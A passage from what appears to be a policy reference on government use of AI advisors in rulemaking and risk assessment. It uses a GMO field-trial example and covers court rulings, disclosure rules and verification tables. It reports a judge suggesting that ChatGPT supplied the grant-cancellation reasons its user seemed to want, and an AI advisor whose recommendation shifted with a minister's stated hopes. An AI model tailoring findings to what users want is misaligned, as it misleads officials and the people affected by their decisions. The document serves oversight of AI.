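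Sorting comments is probably the safest of these uses. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. But labels can leave out important details. If a neighbour's letter is counted only as opposing the field trial, people who read the tally won't learn that the letter also mentions a spring that appears on no map.

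The main legal worry is that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but usually nobody can say how a current AI system reached its conclusion. Lauren McFerran, of the American union federation's technology institute, made this point on the panel covered by Government Executive and sponsored by a left-leaning coalition. The worry is serious but easy to overstate, because courts can't see an official's thinking either and review the written record instead. An agency that has checked each step and can give its own reasons may not need to explain the model's inner workings. An agency is legally vulnerable if only the model's output connects the evidence to the decision.

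The most relevant ruling so far is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, found that the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million was unlawful. A DOGE employee had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked it to answer, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define the term. ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's exhibit as related to DEI because the museum wanted to make it "inclusive".

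The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that the government could not name one case in which the employee had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and spared a grant. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied the reasons the user seemed to want, which would be sycophancy.

DOGE staff typed the name of the endowment's acting chair on the cancellation letters, which made him appear responsible for decisions he had not made. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had produced the reasons, and DOGE rejected his request to spare some of the grants.

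The ruling is a limited guide. McMahon decided the case on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, and did not apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The case is now before an appeals court, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The ruling also doesn't settle what a court would do about a flawed AI-assisted rule. The administration has asked the Supreme Court whether judges may strike down agency rules for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If they may not, a flawed rule could still apply to people who never sued.

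Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit (2026), has dealt with lawyers whose briefs cited invented cases. It treated signing and filing the brief as the offence, so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or an AI tool made the error. The rule applies to lawyers, but a ministry could sensibly adopt it for whoever signs a finding.

### What officials have to disclose

American law does not clearly require agencies to disclose every use of AI. Jordan Ascher, a policy counsel, argues that agencies probably must answer public comments that make a case for disclosure, which would give the public an easy way to press the question. Courts may also order disclosure. In June 2025, in a case about cancelled grants, Judge William Young granted a request about AI use (*Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, 2025). The order gives no reasons, so it is a weak precedent, but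 an agency should expect that a court may one day read its prompts.

An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that agencies and courts need to know at least how a model was trained, so they can judge whether improper factors influenced it. It adds that federal rules for buying most outside AI systems obstruct access to this information. Training information would help, but it wouldn't show what influenced a particular report. The swap test gives more direct evidence of that, and the ministry can run it without the developer's cooperation.

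The White House finalised two memoranda on AI use across the federal government in April 2025, according to National Law Review. One of them, M-25-21, asks for testing, an impact assessment and human oversight when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Outsiders may not be able to read the impact assessments, as EPA has refused to release its own.

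In Europe, the law on AI may matter less to the ministry than older law on scientific advice. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on listed uses, most of which concern decisions about individuals, such as hiring, policing and welfare benefits. An AI system that advises on soil bacteria would probably not be listed. But the EU's directive on releasing genetically modified organisms requires a risk assessment and public consultation before a field trial, whatever software the ministry uses.

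In 2002 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which the drug company Pfizer had challenged. The EU had imposed the ban against the advice of its own scientific committee. The court held that public authorities decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and that scientific expertise alone does not entitle anyone to exercise public power. It also held that an authority that rejects its experts' advice has to explain why, with reasons of at least the same scientific quality. That would be a good rule for a minister who prefers the AI advisor's figure to the ecologists', though the duty may not apply directly to an AI report, because it isn't the opinion of an official committee.

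Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, with some exemptions. The government's principles on scientific advice also say that ministers should publicly explain decisions that go against it. In 2012, the transport department cancelled a competition for a major rail franchise after finding serious errors in its modelling. A review then recommended that a senior official be responsible for each model on which important government business depends. The case for appointing such an official is stronger for the ministry's advisor than for most spreadsheets.

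### The value judgement inside a recommendation

A recommendation to approve the field trial includes a judgement about acceptable risk, even if the report never mentions one. The ministry's central estimate is an expected loss of €410,000, of which €400,000 comes from damage to soils across the region. The expected benefit is €3 million. Comparing the two sums directly treats a euro of regional damage as no worse than a euro of fertiliser saved. Someone who counts each euro of regional damage as ten gets

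€10,000 + 10 × €400,000 = €4.01 million,

and the same evidence now favours refusal. The advice changes at a weight of about 7.5.

That weight depends on the chance that a spread damages the region, which is uncertain. If the chance is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the advice changes to refusal only at a weight of about 75. If it is one in ten, the advice already favours refusal at a weight of 1.

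AI systems may have consistent tendencies in how much risk they accept. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks (steering a simulated drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money). In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a choice, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from most cautious to most aggressive. The researchers then fitted a curve showing how the choices changed with the rated danger, and used its average height as the measure of risk attitude. They did this to distinguish a model that rates the danger as low from one that rates it as high but accepts it.

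Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task but the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task agreed only weakly with the order in the other two (a correlation of 0.33, which could easily be chance). The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people.

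The evidence comes from only six models, and perfect consistency appears only after the exception is removed. The danger ratings may not be comparable, since one model's 60 could mean the same as another's 40, and the method would count that as a difference in attitude. None of the tasks was a technology assessment. Still, the results make it plausible that switching models could change a recommendation even if both models gave the same probabilities. If several models all rate a risk as acceptable, that may be because they have a similar narrow range of attitudes, which the public does not share.

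The ministry can estimate the weight its advisor gives to regional damage by submitting the same dossier many times and changing only the chance of that damage. Suppose the recommendation switches from approval to refusal at about 1 in 2,000. The expected regional damage is then €1 million, against a benefit of about €3 million, so the recommendations imply a weight of about 3. Unlike the advisor, which nobody elected, a minister who chose 3 would have to defend it to the neighbours, who carry most of the risk while wheat farmers get most of the savings.

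The simplest precaution is to ask for no recommendation. If the minister wants one, the ministry can first state the criterion, within legal limits, and ask the advisor to apply it. The recommendation could then be "approve if regional damage counts for less than 7.5 times its cost, otherwise refuse", and the minister would have to say publicly whether the government counts it for less than that.

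### The CRAFT principles

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, offer five rules for policymakers:

- **Control:** people decide what the model does, choose the model and the data deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it.
- **Rigour:** they treat the output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources.
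- **Accountability:** a specific person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- **Fairness:** they look for groups and views that the model under-represents and bring them in from other sources.
- **Transparency:** they disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it contributed substance than when it only polished the language.

These principles are sensible, and the one about staying able to work without the model is easy to neglect until the supplier changes its terms. But they don't specify how many claims to check, what error rate is too high, what to do with an estimate that nobody can check against a source, or when new evidence should reopen a decision. They also leave out that the named person needs the power to say no, as the case of the acting chair in the grants example shows.

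The paper's own disclosure shows how much "proportionate" leaves to judgement. Fourie and colleagues report that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit. That is more than most authors reveal, but the disclosure doesn't name the model or its version. This is fine for a short policy brief but would be a serious omission in the ministry's file.

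### A graded table of permitted uses

The table below is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. It is meant for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. Like FDA's seven-step scheme, it calls for more evidence when the decision depends more on the AI output.

| Permitted use | Tests | Review | Record | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | A trial search for studies that staff already know | Readers open every source they go on to use | Model, date and purpose | The official who uses it |
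| Source of checked facts | Error rate in a random sample of claims | A specialist checks every fact the decision depends on | Document and page for each fact | The specialist who checked |
| One input among several | Calibration and range tests on unpublished cases, the swap test, and removal of evidence | Experts write down their own estimates first, and one reviewer tries to refute the AI's | All prompts, runs and model versions, with the other estimates | An expert who can explain the estimate without the report |
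| Main basis for a finding | All of the above, with pass marks set in advance, on enough similar cases at similar probabilities | A blind second assessment and a refutation team | The full file for reviewers, with objections and answers published | A senior official with the power and time to reject it |

The table has no row for making the decision. The ministry can delegate work on its findings, but the minister still chooses among its options.

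Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* suggests that language models may be well suited to reviewing literature, setting out competing views, finding weaknesses in draft proposals and drafting analyses. Most of that work fits in the first two rows, so the heavier requirements need not delay every file. A ministry could relax them further for decisions that would do little harm if wrong and are easy to reverse.

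To find the right row, officials can cross out the AI output and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the finding. If it doesn't, the output is the main basis. Different parts of one report can belong in different rows, as they do in the ministry's case:

| Part of the advisor's report | Permitted use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of studies on related strains | Background reading | It may omit important studies |
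| The genes the applicant inserted | Source of checked facts | An official can compare them with the application |
| Survival in local soil | One input among several | Only one in five of the advisor's ranges contained the measured value, and an experiment is feasible |
| Spread of 25 metres | Background reading, to help choose where to take samples | Another plausible formula gives very different results at 100 metres |
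| 0.2 percent chance of persistence | One input among several, at most | Nobody has tested the advisor at such small probabilities |
| "Approve without a buffer strip" | None | It contains a value judgement, and it changed with the minister's stated hopes |

Without the ecologists' own figures and some independent evidence, the 0.2 percent would become the main basis, and it doesn't meet the requirements for that.

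The named person should sign a short statement that they knew which parts came from AI, had the authority to reject them and can give the reasons for the finding. The ministry should also keep a log of every AI finding that this person rejects or changes. If 5 percent of the advisor's findings are wrong, the chance that 100 of them contain no error is 0.6 percent. An official who has accepted all 100 may have an unusually accurate advisor or may not be checking the findings. The ministry can test this by planting errors and seeing whether the official catches them.

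### What should reopen the decision

Before it approves the trial, the ministry should list the events that would reopen its decision, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to play down new evidence. The EU's directive on genetically modified organisms already supplies part of this list. It requires the authority to evaluate and publish new information that could significantly affect the risks, and allows it to change, suspend or end the trial in response.

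The trial should stop if the bacterium is confirmed to persist outside the plot. Even a single case would be strong evidence against the advisor's estimate of 0.2 percent, because it would be 25 times as likely if the true rate were 5 percent. The decision should be reopened if a new survival study moves the rate outside the range the ministry assumed, or if a study on which a finding depends is retracted.

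The planned use may also change. A finding about a single one-year trial doesn't cover a ten-year programme at 50 sites, even if the applicant calls it an extension.

A change of model version is different because it provides no new evidence about soil. If the ministry uses the advisor only once, a later version doesn't invalidate the old report. If the advisor will keep interpreting soil samples during the trial, the ministry should rerun its saved questions and the original dossier before switching. Suppose the old version's estimates average 0.2 percent over 20 runs and the new version's average 0.5 percent, with the same variation between runs as in the swap test. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real, but it doesn't show which version is right. Someone has to find the step where the two reports diverge. If the new report uses a study that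 is missing from the old one, that is a reason to reopen the decision. If the reports differ only in an assumption, the ecologists can judge it. If the ministry has already established that it would make the same choice at 5 percent, it can record the difference and carry on.

The rule must apply to both sides. Otherwise, an applicant whose trial the ministry has refused could try each new model until one gives a lower figure, and the neighbours could do the same to get a higher one. Neither should get a new hearing unless a fact, source or assumption behind the number has changed.

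Reopening a decision helps only while the ministry can still reduce the risk. Withdrawing the permit won't remove a strain that has already settled in the neighbours' soil. The ministry could therefore approve one small plot first, sample the soil downhill after the first heavy rain, and require a new signature before anyone plants the rest.
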